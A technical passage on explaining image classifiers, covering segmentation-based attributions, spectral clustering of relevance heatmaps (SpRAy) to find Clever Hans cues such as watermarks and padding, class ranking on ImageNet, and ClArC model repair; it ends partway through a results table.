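To test XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred images completely, restored the highest-ranked regions first and tracked how quickly the classifier's accuracy recovered. On the network ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.728, well above the 0.579 of the pixel scores it was built from, but Grad-CAM reached 0.727 without any segmentation. XRAI led Grad-CAM more clearly at matching the outlines of objects, by 0.836 to 0.742. The outline test is weak evidence, because a map can score well by lying on the object whether or not the model used the object. A correct map of the watermark classifier, for example, would score badly.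 *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) describes such checks as mere proxies for faithfulness.

### Removing whole objects

XRAI's segments have no names, and its algorithm doesn't ensure that they match whole objects. Finding regions that do became easier in 2023 with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines the objects in almost any picture. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM's outlines as regions but doesn't add up a heatmap over them. It hides different combinations of regions, records the model's output each time, and calculates each region's Shapley value, the average amount the region adds to the output.

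With 50,000 sampled combinations, the original model needed more than 24 hours for one image. Sun and colleagues therefore train a small substitute model for each image. It takes a list of the visible regions as input and reuses the original model's last layer. This cuts the time to about four minutes, but the scores describe the original model only as well as the substitute imitates it.

When image regions were revealed in the new method's order of importance, the model's confidence recovered faster than with any of the ten alternatives. The new method scored 83.4 on ImageNet, compared with 76.6 for the next best. Most of the alternatives had to use superpixels, small patches of similar colour, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better outlines rather than better relevance scores. Six graduate students also chose the most understandable explanations for 200 images, with three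 students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred the new method on 137 of those. The students judged how the explanations looked, but were not tested on whether they understood the model any better.

Hiding an object cleanly is difficult. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, applied Shapley values to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. An object's importance depends on how much the wording of the answer changes when the object is hidden. Covering exactly the object's outline leaves a silhouette that the model may still recognise, while covering its whole bounding box can hide parts of neighbouring objects. As a compromise, Goldshmidt covers the box but leaves the neighbours visible.

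Each test image came with a question and one object that a model should need to answer it. With the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the compromise ranked that object first 67 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the exact outline and 58 percent for the box. Picking the object nearest the centre of the picture was right 37 percent of the time. GPT-4o had written the questions and chosen the objects, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's choice of what should matter. If a model answered from some other clue, a correct explanation would be counted as a failure.

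SAM's outlines also overlap. A shirt can have one outline and the person wearing it another, so relevance on the shirt would count twice. Pixels outside every outline would not count at all. The totals then no longer sum to the model's score. *ShapBPT* (2026) adds that the outlines form no hierarchy, so *Explain Any Concept* scores one flat set of regions and can't divide an important region into its parts. *ShapBPT* proposes splitting the image step by step into nested regions instead. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) starts with small segments enclosed by edges and merges similar ones until a single region covers the image.

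### Averaging a named region over many images

All of these segmentation methods explain one image at a time. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, name the regions so that they can describe the model across images. They use a segmentation model to look for listed items such as "eyes" or "mane" in each picture, and take the mean relevance within each item. They then average the results for each name over many pictures. An item can appear anywhere in the picture, so this method solves the problem that average heatmaps have with riders and hurdles.

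They tested this by adding watermarks to random corners of zebra pictures and training models to tell zebras from horses. In the resulting table, "watermark" had a mean of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for "mane" and 0.0013 for "hooves".

Another experiment used a dataset in which the training pictures pair each action with one setting, such as climbing with rock walls and diving with water. One network was trained on these pictures alone, and a second was also trained on some with different settings. For all three actions examined, the person had more relevance in the second network, and rock and water generally had less. Even so, "person" was the top item in only one of the six tables.

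The ranking depends on how the average treats pictures that lack an item. Suppose that a watermark appears in 20 of 100 pictures, with a mean relevance of 10 in those pictures, and a mane appears in all 100 with a mean of 3. If the average covers only the pictures that contain the item, the watermark ranks first, with 10 against 3. If missing items count as zero, the mane ranks first, with 3 against 2. Hinns and Martens use both versions and warn that the second can obscure rare cases. The second version also favours whatever the segmentation model detects most easily. In both versions they drop the sign of each mean, so the table does not show whether an item counted for or against the class.

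Somebody also has to choose the names. For ImageNet classes, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions per class and edited the lists by hand. A list of a horse's body parts would not have included a watermark. Newer segmentation models make it easier to try out ideas. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025), for example, outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", but a user still has to think of the phrase. One safeguard is to report how much relevance lies outside all the named regions, since a large remainder suggests that something is missing from the list.

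Some methods discard that remainder. *SAM-Sode* (2026), which explains a detector of tiny bacteria, uses SAM 3's outlines to filter scattered relevance out of the background. This makes the maps tidier, but it could also remove evidence that the detector relied on something in the background.

Even a well-chosen name only identifies where the relevance was. Across 100 pictures of Chihuahuas, Hinns and Martens found that "eyes" ranked highest, but the model could have used their colour, their size or their distance from the nose. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) avoids some of this guesswork with a different kind of classifier, which scores each segment for a list of concepts, uses those scores to calculate the segment's evidence for each class, and then adds up the evidence from all segments. Users can therefore read each segment's contribution directly instead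 of estimating it afterwards. However, the concept scores are limited by the quality of the CLIP model that supplied the training targets, and the approach cannot explain an existing classifier built in the ordinary way.

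## How does clustering heatmaps reveal a model's strategies?

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, so it needs no list of names. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to heatmaps in a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Samek summarized the steps on a slide as "classify, explain, cluster". The model classifies many pictures, LRP produces a heatmap for each prediction, and an algorithm groups the heatmaps.

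### Linking similar heatmaps

SpRAy handles one class at a time. For the horse class, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap of the horse score for each horse picture in the PASCAL VOC test set.

These heatmaps differ in size and shape because the photographs do. To make them comparable, the researchers divided each one into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in every cell, which is called sum pooling. Each heatmap then becomes a list of 400 numbers. Pooling makes the later steps faster and more robust, since relevance that shifts by a few pixels usually stays within the same cell. However, positive and negative relevance in the same cell can cancel out. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave similar results.

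The next step links each heatmap to the ones most like it. The distance between two heatmaps is the ordinary Euclidean distance: subtract the two values in each cell, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Every heatmap gets links to its *k* nearest neighbours, and for *n* heatmaps the researchers set *k* = log *n*. The natural logarithm of 300 is about 5.7, so with 300 pictures each heatmap would have about six neighbours. In symbols, the link between heatmaps *i* and *j* is

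$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i, \text{ or } i \text{ among those of } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The "or" is there because being a near neighbour isn't always mutual. An unusual heatmap still has a nearest neighbour, but many other heatmaps may be closer to that neighbour. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried taking the exact distance into account in the links, and again the results hardly changed.

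The result is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Groups of similar heatmaps have many links within them and few to the rest. The value of *k* follows a rule of thumb from von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). If *k* is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and the algorithm returns those pieces as clusters whether or not they are meaningful. Von Luxburg warns that the outcome can be quite sensitive to such settings and that none of the usual rules has a firm theoretical basis. It therefore makes sense to repeat the analysis with several values of *k* and trust the clusters that keep appearing.

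Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the original paper gives no reason for using this clustering algorithm rather than one of the many others. They suggest that the shape of the clusters may be one reason. Simpler algorithms look for compact, rounded groups. Using a graph also makes it possible to find a long, curved group, in which each heatmap resembles the next but the two ends look quite different.

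### Reading the number of clusters from the eigenvalues

To find groups in the graph, SpRAy uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

Here *W* is the table of all the links $w_{ij}$, and *D* has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. What makes this matrix useful is an identity. Give every heatmap *i* some number $f_i$. Then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

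The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the numbers assigned to linked heatmaps. It is zero only if all linked heatmaps have the same number. This forces every heatmap in a connected graph to have the same number, but if the graph is made of two separate pieces, each piece can have its own.

An eigenvector of *L* is a list of numbers *f* that *L* only rescales, so that $Lf = \lambda f$, where the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Each separate piece of the graph contributes one eigenvalue of zero, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

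Take six heatmaps, three of them dominated by a watermark and three by a rider, and let *k* be 2. Each heatmap's two nearest neighbours are the other two of its kind, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. The Laplacian of one triangle is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying one triangle's matrix by the list (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (3, −3, 0), so 3 is also an eigenvalue, and it occurs twice. The two triangles together have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean that there are two clusters.

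Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose that one watermark picture also has a rider, which creates a weak link between the triangles. The graph is now in one piece and has only one eigenvalue of zero, but the second eigenvalue stays small:

| Link between the triangles | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Weight 0.1 | 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3, 3.136 |
| Weight 1 | 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3, 4.562 |

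The jump from the second eigenvalue to the third, called an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. This is true even if the stray link has full weight. SpRAy allows only full-weight links because its weights are either zero or one. In larger groups, a few stray links matter even less.

The eigengap is a rule of thumb that fails when the clusters overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues reproduced an example of von Luxburg's with random numbers scattered around four centres, at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four groups were separate and four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4, those four were no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8, the gap had disappeared. Von Luxburg notes that when groups overlap this much, even a person would struggle to count them.

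For their experiments, the researchers used a normalised version of the Laplacian,

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L\, D^{-1/2}$$

which adjusts for how many links each heatmap has. The two separate triangles then have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the count of zeros is the same. The advantage is that the eigenvalues of classes with different numbers of pictures become comparable.

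Eigenvalues suggest how many clusters there are, and eigenvectors show which heatmap belongs where. In the example with the weak link, the second eigenvector is roughly (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1), with positive numbers for one triangle and negative numbers for the other. With more clusters, the method takes several eigenvectors, so each heatmap has a short list of numbers instead of 400. A simple algorithm called k-means then divides up these lists. It starts with as many centres as there should be clusters, assigns each heatmap to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heatmaps, and repeats this until nothing changes. (The *k* in its name is the number of clusters, not the number of neighbours.)

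As an optional last step, an algorithm called t-SNE plots each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together. The plot doesn't determine the clusters, but it lets a person see them and look at the heatmaps in each one.

### Four clusters of horses

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. With four clusters, Lapuschkin and colleagues found these groups:

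- pictures in which the classifier used the horse and its rider
- portrait-format pictures in which it used the watermark
- pictures in which it used wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding event
- landscape-format pictures in which it used the watermark

Because there are two gaps, the count of four clusters is open to dispute. In the t-SNE plot, the two watermark groups stood well apart from one large cloud. The hurdle pictures were probably less separate from that cloud, which would explain why three clusters also fit.

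The researchers already knew about the watermark from individual heatmaps, so this result is a check that SpRAy can find a known fault rather than a discovery. But the clusters also show which pictures throughout the test set the classifier handled by relying on the watermark, whereas the earlier editing test showed only that the watermark could change its answer on particular pictures.

For the deep network's horse heatmaps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single cluster. Within it, the heatmaps varied gradually, from those for pictures with a prominent horse and rider to those for pictures with a lot of evidence against "horse".

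SpRAy can also help people decide which classes to look at. A small second eigenvalue suggests that a class contains separate groups, so Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all twenty classes by it. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Most classes showed no sign of separate groups. Among the boats, one or two loosely attached groups stood out, and their heatmaps had similar patterns of relevance on the water around and below the boats.

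### Why the photographs themselves did not reveal the watermark

The watermark is visible in the photographs, but when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they found only one cluster of horse pictures, arranged by the colours and layout of the scene.

The watermark covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the distance between two photographs. If photographs are reduced to 400 cells each, with brightness from 0 to 1, a snowy field and a dark forest might differ by 0.5 in every cell, for a squared distance of 400 × 0.25 = 100. A watermark that covers five cells can change the squared distance by at most 5. Two watermarked pictures of different scenes are therefore much further apart than two pictures of the same scene where only one has a watermark.

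A heatmap weights each cell by how much the model relied on it, so scenery the model didn't use has little effect on the distance between two heatmaps. Suppose the watermark receives a relevance of 10 in each of its five cells, and the rest of the picture varies by about 0.2 per cell. Two heatmaps with the watermark in the same place then have a squared distance of about 16, whatever the scenery. The squared distance between a heatmap with the watermark and one without it is more than 500.

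Comparing the two models' performance would not have exposed the watermark either, since they did about equally well on horses. Comparing performance on different groups of pictures can also point to the wrong cue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse pictures by whether they contained a hurdle, both models appeared to do better on those that did. But the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a view the network seems to recognise easily. Only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves. When the pictures were divided by whether they had the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses in watermarked pictures, as expected, while the network was largely unaffected.

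The researchers also applied SpRAy to recordings of networks playing Atari games. The raw images of 931 frames from a game of Breakout split into many small clusters, mostly of frames that were close together in time. The heatmaps formed only two or three, which matched phases of the game. One covered the early part, when the wall was mostly intact, and another the end, when the ball had got through the tunnel and was bouncing above the wall.

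### The padding around aeroplanes

The most convincing result came from the deep network, which had seemed to recognise objects by their own features. This network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels, padded the shorter side to match by repeating the pixels at the edge, and used the central 227 by 227 pixels. A landscape photograph therefore gets extra strips at the top and bottom. If it shows an aeroplane in flight, these strips are usually smooth and blue.

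Most classes had fairly even steps between their smallest eigenvalues after the first, but the network's aeroplane heatmaps had several large gaps. In one small cluster, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The researchers had missed this pattern when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all twenty classes by eye.

The photographs of aeroplanes also formed clusters, with planes against a clear blue sky in one and planes on the ground in another. These clusters show that the dataset contains many pictures of blue sky, but the heatmaps were needed to show that the network was using the edge of the picture.

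To test the idea, Lapuschkin and colleagues instead mirrored the photograph into the strips, cropped it to a square, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. All of these changes lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did.

The fall with noise is weak evidence, because the training pictures probably had no noisy strips and the unfamiliarity alone might have lowered the score. Pictures without aeroplanes provide a better test. Filling the strips in these pictures with sky blue raised the aeroplane score on average. The effect was larger for roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which have strips at the top and bottom, than for roughly 900 portrait pictures, which have them at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the relevance was mainly at the top and bottom.

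These changes in average scores do not show how many pictures the network would have labelled differently. The network also used the aeroplanes themselves. When noise replaced the plain strips, the score fell, but the heatmap over the original photograph stayed almost the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues still warn that the network might raise many false alarms if connected to a camera pointed at the sky.

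The network's outside-inside relevance ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest for any class, so by that measure it seemed to rely very little on the background. But the ratio averages over all aeroplane pictures, and the strips mattered strongly in only a small group of them. SpRAy found the cue because it kept that group separate.

### Why a cluster is not yet a concept

SpRAy groups the heatmaps automatically, but a person still has to name each cluster. People wrote the four descriptions of the horse clusters, for example. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without any human interaction, but they also call it semi-automated, which is more accurate.

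A person also has to judge whether a strategy is a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that unusual clusters in general can come from valid behaviour as well as from spurious cues. A small cluster of medical images might reflect a hospital's label or a rare form of the disease that the model has correctly learned to recognise.

Averaging the heatmaps in each cluster can make the clusters easier to read. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does this for networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An average over a cluster is less blurred than an average over a whole class, because the heatmaps in a cluster are already similar. But the average is still a heatmap that the reader has to interpret.

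The clusters may not match strategies one to one. Samek and Müller describe each cluster as one prediction strategy, which would give the Fisher vector classifier four strategies for horses. But in two of the clusters the classifier uses the same watermark, and only the format of the photographs differs.

This is probably because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. If the grid covers the whole picture, a watermark 100 pixels wide takes up about four of the twenty columns in a picture 480 pixels wide, but about six in one 320 pixels wide. The same mark therefore falls on different cells in landscape and portrait pictures.

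The distance formula also ignores how far apart the relevant cells are. Suppose again that a watermark puts a relevance of 10 in five cells. If it falls on five different cells in another picture, the squared distance between the two heatmaps is 5 × 100 + 5 × 100 = 1,000, while the squared distance from either of them to an empty heatmap is only 500. SpRAy therefore treats two heatmaps with the watermark in different places as less alike than a heatmap with the watermark and an empty one.

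Something similar happened in the pinball game, where a network had learned to keep scoring by moving the ball up and down through one target. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two clusters for this phase, one with the ball high and one with the ball low, although the network was using the same strategy throughout.

Conversely, one cluster can contain several strategies. The network's relevance for horses lay mostly on the animals and their riders, which appear in different places and sizes. If it recognised some horses by the head and others by the legs, those heatmaps would not necessarily form separate groups, because heads and legs do not always fall in the same cells of the heatmap. A single cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single strategy. SpRAy is best at finding cues that stay in the same place, such as watermarks, padding and the water at the bottom of a boat picture.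 Many dataset faults are of this kind, so the method is useful despite this limitation.

Some images can be lined up before clustering. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps each heatmap of a brain scan to a standard brain template, so that each position matches the same part of the brain in every patient. Photographs of horses have no such template. For future work, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested clustering the Fourier transforms of the heatmaps. A Fourier transform describes a pattern by the strengths and positions of the waves that make it up. The strengths stay the same if the whole pattern moves and wraps around at the edges, so using them alone might group heatmaps that highlight the same watermark in different places. It would also discard the position, which revealed the padding.

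Position can't separate two cues that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a meadow. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering relevance from a deeper layer of the network, where such cues are more likely to pass through separate channels. They also trained a network on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. Here the clusters did match the strategies: the zeros formed two clear clusters, one that the network recognised by colour and another that it recognised by shape. This is an easy case, with two equally large groups and a striking cue. In Delzer and Bender's harder tests, SpRAy struggled with complex cues and very small groups.

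Each heatmap goes into exactly one cluster. If the classifier used both the watermark and the rider in a picture, the heatmap goes into whichever cluster it resembles more, and the summary omits the other cue. The size of the watermark clusters is therefore only a rough guide to how often the classifier used the watermark.

### Choosing examples, or grouping by rank

Before SpRAy, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) had already proposed a way to summarise a model from many local explanations. It introduced LIME, an attribution method that makes small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It also introduced SP-LIME, which selects a few explanations for a person to read. SP stands for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property the selection relies on.

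SP-LIME assumes that a person has time for only *B* explanations, so these should cover as many important features as possible without repetition. Let $W_{ij}$ now be the size of feature *j*'s weight in explanation *i*. For text, where each feature is a word, the method calculates the overall importance of a feature and the coverage of a selection *V* as

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ used in } V} I_j$$

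It then adds explanations one at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Suppose two explanations use the same two words, with importances of 3 and 2, and a third uses a different word with an importance of 1. The method first picks one of the first two, for a coverage of 5. The other would add nothing, so the method picks the third explanation next, for a total of 6. This approach always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage.

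SP-LIME's selection helped people choose the better of two text classifiers that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One classifier relied on accidental cues, such as words in the message headers. It was right 94.0 percent of the time on the original test set, but only 57.3 percent on a new set of web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, was right 88.6 percent of the time on the original set and 69.0 percent on the web pages. Participants looked at six explanations from each classifier and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. They chose correctly much more often when SP-LIME had selected the examples than when the selection was random.

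For the horse pictures, a selection like this might include one with a rider, one with a hurdle and one with a watermark. It would not show that a fifth of the pictures had the watermark, because SP-LIME selects examples without dividing the rest into groups. SP-LIME also needs features that mean the same thing in every input, as the word "host" does across messages, but a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. The paper suggests that colour histograms might serve as features for images and leaves this to future work.

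Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe a method closer to SpRAy, called Global Attribution Mapping. It also groups explanations, but it compares them as rankings. It first turns each explanation into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One of its distance measures then looks at every pair of features and adds a penalty if two explanations rank the pair in opposite orders:

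$$d(\sigma, \pi) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,[\text{the order of } i \text{ and } j \text{ differs}], \qquad w_i = \sigma_i \pi_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $\pi_i$ are feature *i*'s shares in the two explanations, and the bracket equals 1 if the explanations rank the two features differently and 0 otherwise. If one explanation gives features A and B shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.28 × 0.18, or about 0.05. If both rank A above B, the distance is zero, even if the shares differ. Because the shares are multiplied, disagreements about important features add more to the distance than disagreements about minor ones.

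The method represents each group by its most central explanation and reports how many cases the group contains. In a test on artificial data, only feature A was informative for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. With LIME explanations, the method divided 2,000 cases into groups of 953 and 1,047, close to the correct 1,000 each. With Integrated Gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 cases, and their sizes varied greatly with the baseline. Grouping cannot correct for a poor choice of attribution method or settings, in this method or in SpRAy.

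Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 55 people who build credit models whether Global Attribution Mapping or SP-LIME gave them a more intuitive idea of how to improve a model. The answers split almost equally between the two methods and "no preference".

In Ibrahim and colleagues' test on mushrooms, the groups were easy to interpret because the features already had names, such as odour, habitat and spore print colour. They limited their method to this kind of data and excluded images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. The same is true of a cell in SpRAy's grid, which can contain a watermark in one photograph and a hoof in another.

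## How well does heatmap clustering work on large and difficult datasets?

PASCAL VOC has only twenty classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could look through the eigenvalues of every class by hand. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures, far too many to examine this way. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes automatically, so a person can start with the most suspicious ones. Later work has tried the method on small datasets, which are difficult because only a handful of pictures may break the link between a misleading cue and a class.

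### Ranking classes by how distinct their clusters are

SpRAy's eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of numbers. The new score takes these lists and a division into clusters, and compares the distance between the clusters with the spread inside them. The comparison comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for separating groups. If each heatmap has just one number, the score is essentially

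$$R = \frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the number for heatmap *i*, $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster *k*, and μ is the average of all the heatmaps.

In the earlier example with a weak link between two triangles, the six heatmaps had the numbers 1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1 and −1. The two clusters average 0.98 and −0.98, so the numerator is 1.92, the denominator is 0.0048, and *R* is about 400. If the numbers instead ran evenly from 1 down to −1 (1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1), the same split would give an *R* of 0.72 divided by 0.64, or about 1.1.

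A class's separability score, τ, is the average of *R* over several different clusterings of its heatmaps. This avoids having to choose one number of clusters for each class, which was already debatable for the horses.

### Tinted digits

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on cues they had planted. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version, they tinted 20 percent of the pictures of one digit and left all other pictures white. They then trained a small network on each version.

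To test whether a network had learned the tint, they then tinted every picture in the validation set. A network that ignores colour should still get 98 or 99 percent right, as it did on untinted pictures, while one that relies on colour should label almost everything as the digit that had the tint in training.

The separability score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the tinted pictures fell below 30 percent, so the networks had learned the tint. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned it, and their separability scores were low.

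The score was inaccurate for two digits. The network for 8 often labelled tinted digits as 8, but the score for 8 was close to zero. The digit 1 had a high score even though the tint affected its network's labels comparatively little.

This was a fairly easy test, since a fifth of the class had the cue and the tint coloured the whole digit. It also depended on Anders and colleagues keeping the relevance of red, green and blue separate at each pixel, which they did because they knew that colour mattered. Heatmaps usually show the sum of the three values, and someone who didn't suspect colour might have used the sum and lost the information.

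A simpler approach is to skip the heatmaps and look for pictures with unusual activations. Anders and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on small photographs, using a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In one dataset, they added the patch to pictures from other classes and relabelled them as "airplane". This imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone alters the training data so that a hidden mark triggers a particular answer. The method ranked these pictures as the most unusual, with no mistakes.

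In the other dataset, they put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplane pictures, and the method did hardly better than chance. An aeroplane with a small patch stands out less among other aeroplanes than a frog labelled "airplane" does. The result explains why Clever Hans cues are hard to find from activations alone. The researchers didn't run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the result doesn't show how much better it would have done.

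### A thousand classes of photographs

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used VGG-16, a well-known convolutional network, and ranked the classes by their separability scores. Several of the clusters they found contained suspicious cues:

- "garbage truck": pictures with the same watermark in the bottom-left corner
- "carton": pictures with Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark, in Latin letters, at the bottom right
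- "stole" (a kind of shawl): mannequins wearing stoles, with a lot of relevance on the mannequin's head
- "laptop": near-copies of one computer-generated laptop, always from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid

To test the score more generally, the researchers checked by hand whether the pictures in 103 classes contained a likely Clever Hans cue. They chose the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 at random. Within each set, they then measured how well the score ranked classes with such a cue above classes without one.

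It worked well among the 20 highest-scoring classes, but only about as well as chance in the other two sets. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but that a low score does not rule it out.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. The 63 random classes should cover the whole range of scores, so a generally reliable score should have ranked them well too. The researchers explain that they found few suspicious cues in this set, which makes the estimate less certain. But the test mainly supports using the top of the ranking as a place to start looking. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective. And a suspicious cue in the pictures doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

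The researchers tested some of the cues by adding them to validation images from 100 classes. The cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle" made an uncorrected network's accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters from "carton" also reduced accuracy. To the researchers' surprise, the "garbage truck" watermark made little difference, even though it had formed a clear cluster with high relevance. Perhaps this is because a watermark can add to the evidence for "garbage truck" but still be too weak to outweigh, say, a clearly visible dog.

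### Clustering relevance from inner layers

SpRAy tends to miss cues whose position changes from picture to picture. The deeper layers of a network depend less on exact position, so Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevance that LRP assigns to neurons in inner layers.

They report three classes in detail. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the separability score was highest at the pixels. The most distinct mountain bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark, which are in the same place in each picture. For "swimming trunks", the score was highest at an intermediate layer.

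To find which cluster was responsible for a high score, the researchers recalculated the score with each cluster left out in turn. The cluster whose removal lowers the score most is the most distinct. When they divided the swimming trunks class into 32 clusters, the two most distinct contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them. Checking only the most distinct cluster would have missed this problem.

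A high score therefore means a class's heatmaps fall into sharply different groups. These groups may come from a watermark, a set of near-identical pictures, or a valid variety of the object. A low score means no group stands out, but the network may still use a misleading cue, as it did for the digit 8. A cue in nearly every picture of a class could also escape detection, because it would make all the heatmaps alike instead of forming a separate group.

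### Using clusters to repair a model

Once a person has decided that a cluster shows a fault, its pictures can help to correct the model. Anders and colleagues call their approach Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The pictures in the suspicious cluster serve as examples with the cue, and other pictures of the same class serve as examples without it. From these two sets, the method calculates a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that separates them. One version of ClArC then adds the cue to training pictures from all classes and trains the network further, so that the cue no longer points to any one class. The other version, called projective ClArC, inserts a step into the network that removes the cue from every picture's activations:

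$$h(a) = a - v\,(v^\top a) + v\,(v^\top z)$$

Here *a* is the picture's list of activations, *v* is the direction of the cue, with length 1, and *z* is the average for pictures without the cue. For example, if the cue lies along the first number and pictures without it average 0.2 there, the activations (3, 5) become (0.2, 5). Every picture then has the same amount of the cue, so the network can't use it to tell classes apart.

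Anders and colleagues applied the projective version to a network that classifies photographs of skin. In the ISIC 2019 dataset, colourful plasters appear only next to a type of harmless mole, so a network might mistake a cancer beside a plaster for something benign. When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations at a late layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the repair returned it almost to its original value.

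The researchers used the same direction to cause the damage and to undo it, so the repair would have worked in this test even if the direction had represented something other than plasters. They recognised this problem and also made heatmaps for the direction itself. At the late layer, the heatmaps lay precisely on the plasters. At an earlier layer, they were more diffuse, and the repair sometimes reduced the relevance of the mole as well.

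The direction can also fail outside the class it came from. In a network that classified faces as male or female, shirt collars counted as evidence for "male". The researchers calculated the collar direction from hand-picked pictures of men, since the dataset had few women with collars. In pictures of women, the direction sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace instead of a collar.

### When only a few pictures lack the cue

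ClArC and several other repair methods require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can supply these labels when data are scarce. They used five tasks with two classes each, and for four of them they made two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the "98/2" version, the cue appeared in 98 percent of one class and 2 percent of the other. In the "50/2" version, it appeared in half of one class and 2 percent of the other. In each version, the 2 percent amounts to only ten pictures, eight for training and two for validation.

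The fifth dataset contains microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, and the researchers used it unchanged. Its groups are also unequal in size, but the smallest still has 93 training pictures.

The networks learned the misleading cues thoroughly. In the simplest task, they had to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, and the cue was the brightness of the background. In the 98/2 version, the network's accuracy averaged 51.1 percent across the four combinations of class and cue, and was 1.8 percent on the worst combination.

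The table shows what percentage of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to a small group belonged there. The 98/2 versions have two small groups and the 50/2 versions have one.

| Task | Misleading cue | Version | Correct labels in the small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 98/2 | 100% and 81.8% |
| | | 50/2 | 100% |
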